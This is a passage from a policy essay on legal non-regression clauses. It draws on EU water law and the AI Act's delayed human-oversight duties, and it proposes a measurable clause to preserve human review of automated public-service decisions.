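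The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026) put the Weser definition into law and added two exemptions. One covers projects whose harm is no longer detectable after a year, or after three years for harm to living things. The other covers moving polluted water or sediment without increasing total pollution, provided the receiving water already fails the chemical standards for most of the pollutants involved. The European Commission's *Guidance for the implementation of the Water Framework Directive* (2026) points out that neither exemption requires an overriding public interest.

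Lawmakers gave the practical reason that court rulings, longer lists of pollutants and stricter limits had made the ban harder to apply. For each pollutant, a river either passes or fails, so if the EU tightens the limit for nickel, a river that used to pass may now fail, and any further increase in nickel then counts as deterioration.

Environmental campaigners at the EEB object in *EU Council adopts improved water quality standards* that the exemptions weaken the ban. Mining companies want it weakened further. In a February 2026 statement, Euromines asked for an exemption that would not rule out any type of case from the outset. The exemption for short-term harm seems reasonable, since building a bridge may muddy a river for a few months and somebody has to check afterwards that the river recovered. The other exemption is more worrying because it allows the receiving water to become permanently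 dirtier.

The amended directive also requires countries to guarantee "at least the same level of protection as the existing Union legislation" when they use the exemptions. It doesn't specify the date to which "existing" refers. If the existing legislation includes the ban as the CJEU interpreted it in 2022, the exemption for short-term harm already offers less protection.

### Objections

These clauses can protect bad rules along with good ones. Suppose a law requires an official to sign every benefit decision, and the signatures have become meaningless. Repealing the law would still look like a reduction in human control. A clause can avoid this by protecting a result, such as the share of wrong decisions that people get corrected, instead of a procedure. Governments may also be slower to raise a standard if they can't easily lower it again. The Brussels ruling adds to that risk because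 it made even an announced timetable a baseline. Governments should be able to declare a trial in advance, with an end date, so that ending it doesn't count as a reduction.

Another objection is that standstill clauses are undemocratic, because the majority that passed the old law had no better claim to rule than the one that wants to change it. The usual reply is that standstill duties mostly require reasons and evidence, and leave the decision with the present majority if it provides them. That is a fair answer for Belgium, although unelected judges still decide whether the evidence is good enough. The objection matters less for clauses that are easier to amend, though these are also less durable. The Water Framework Directive, for example, is ordinary legislation. Its ban binds authorities that issue permits, but the EU's lawmakers could rewrite it if they found the CJEU's interpretation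 inconvenient.

The most serious objection is that protection can disappear while the legal text stays the same. A government can keep the right to a human review and dismiss half the reviewers. The EU-UK agreement partly covers this by treating a failure to enforce the law effectively as a reduction in protection. The water directive goes further by requiring authorities to measure the river itself, but they have some choice over where they measure. The European Commission encourages them to designate "mixing zones" near a discharge pipe, where pollution above the limit doesn't count as long as the rest of the water body complies.

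### The AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act has no non-regression clause, and lawmakers have already amended it. The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14's requirement that people be able to oversee them effectively. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that assesses benefit claims, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems built into products.

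Other changes made the act stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The EU's AI Office also gained a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

Whether the delay is a step backwards depends on the reference point.

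| Compared with | Effect on stand-alone systems |
|---|---|
| The law before the AI Act | No reduction |
| Duties in force in July 2026 | No reduction |
| The timetable adopted in 2024 | Human oversight becomes a duty 16 months late |

The Belgian judges rejected the argument in the second row, which Brussels made about its traffic ban. They would presumably use the third row if Belgium had passed a law like this on its own.

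In November 2025 more than a hundred civil-society organisations called the EU's wider package of digital reforms a rollback of rights. Non-regression provides little legal basis for that objection, because *Repubblika* restricts member states, not the EU's own lawmakers, and concerns the rule of law.

The delay would have a better chance of passing the Belgian test than the Brussels delay did. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. Detailed requirements are hard to meet while they are still being written. But the delay covers every high-risk duty, and an agency doesn't need a technical standard to let an official overturn a benefit refusal. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for simple duties like this.

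Britain has loosened a rule on human control more directly. Under its data protection law, organisations used to be able to let software alone make important decisions about people only in limited cases, such as when the person had explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions much more widely, except when they rely on sensitive information such as health records. People must still be able to contest a decision and have a human intervene. The text of the law can't show how much control people have lost, because that depends on how often they use these rights and what the human then does.

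### What a clause on human control would measure

A clause for public services might read: "For each type of decision, the share of disputes that an official fully re-examines must not fall more than five percentage points below its 2027 level, unless parliament has approved the reason."

The fixed year guards against a large decline made in small steps. If the share starts at 80% and falls by four points a year, the second cut already breaches the clause.

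The words "in no type of decision" follow the Weser judgment. Without them, an agency could make up for re-examining fewer disputes about child custody by re-examining more about parking fines. The clause should also define which disputes it covers, so that an agency can't leave out everyone who applied through a chatbot, much as a mixing zone leaves out the water near a discharge pipe. If the share re-examined is already very low for some type of decision, say under 20%, any further fall should count.

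An independent body would need to measure the share, using test cases and checks of real files instead of relying on signatures. If it examined 1,000 disputes of each type every year, the difference between two years would be uncertain by about four points, so five points is about the smallest fall a court could rely on. A smaller agency might have to combine several years of data.

As with rivers, the size of the fall and the reason for it should be judged separately. An agency flooded with appeals written by chatbots may have a good reason to re-examine a smaller share, but it should still have to report that the share has fallen. Permission for the smaller share should expire after a few years unless parliament renews it.

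Such a clause could protect only the influence people have through legal rights and official procedures, for example by letting a court order an agency to hear more appeals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of people's influence comes from institutions needing their work and taxes, and a court can't make an economy need workers.
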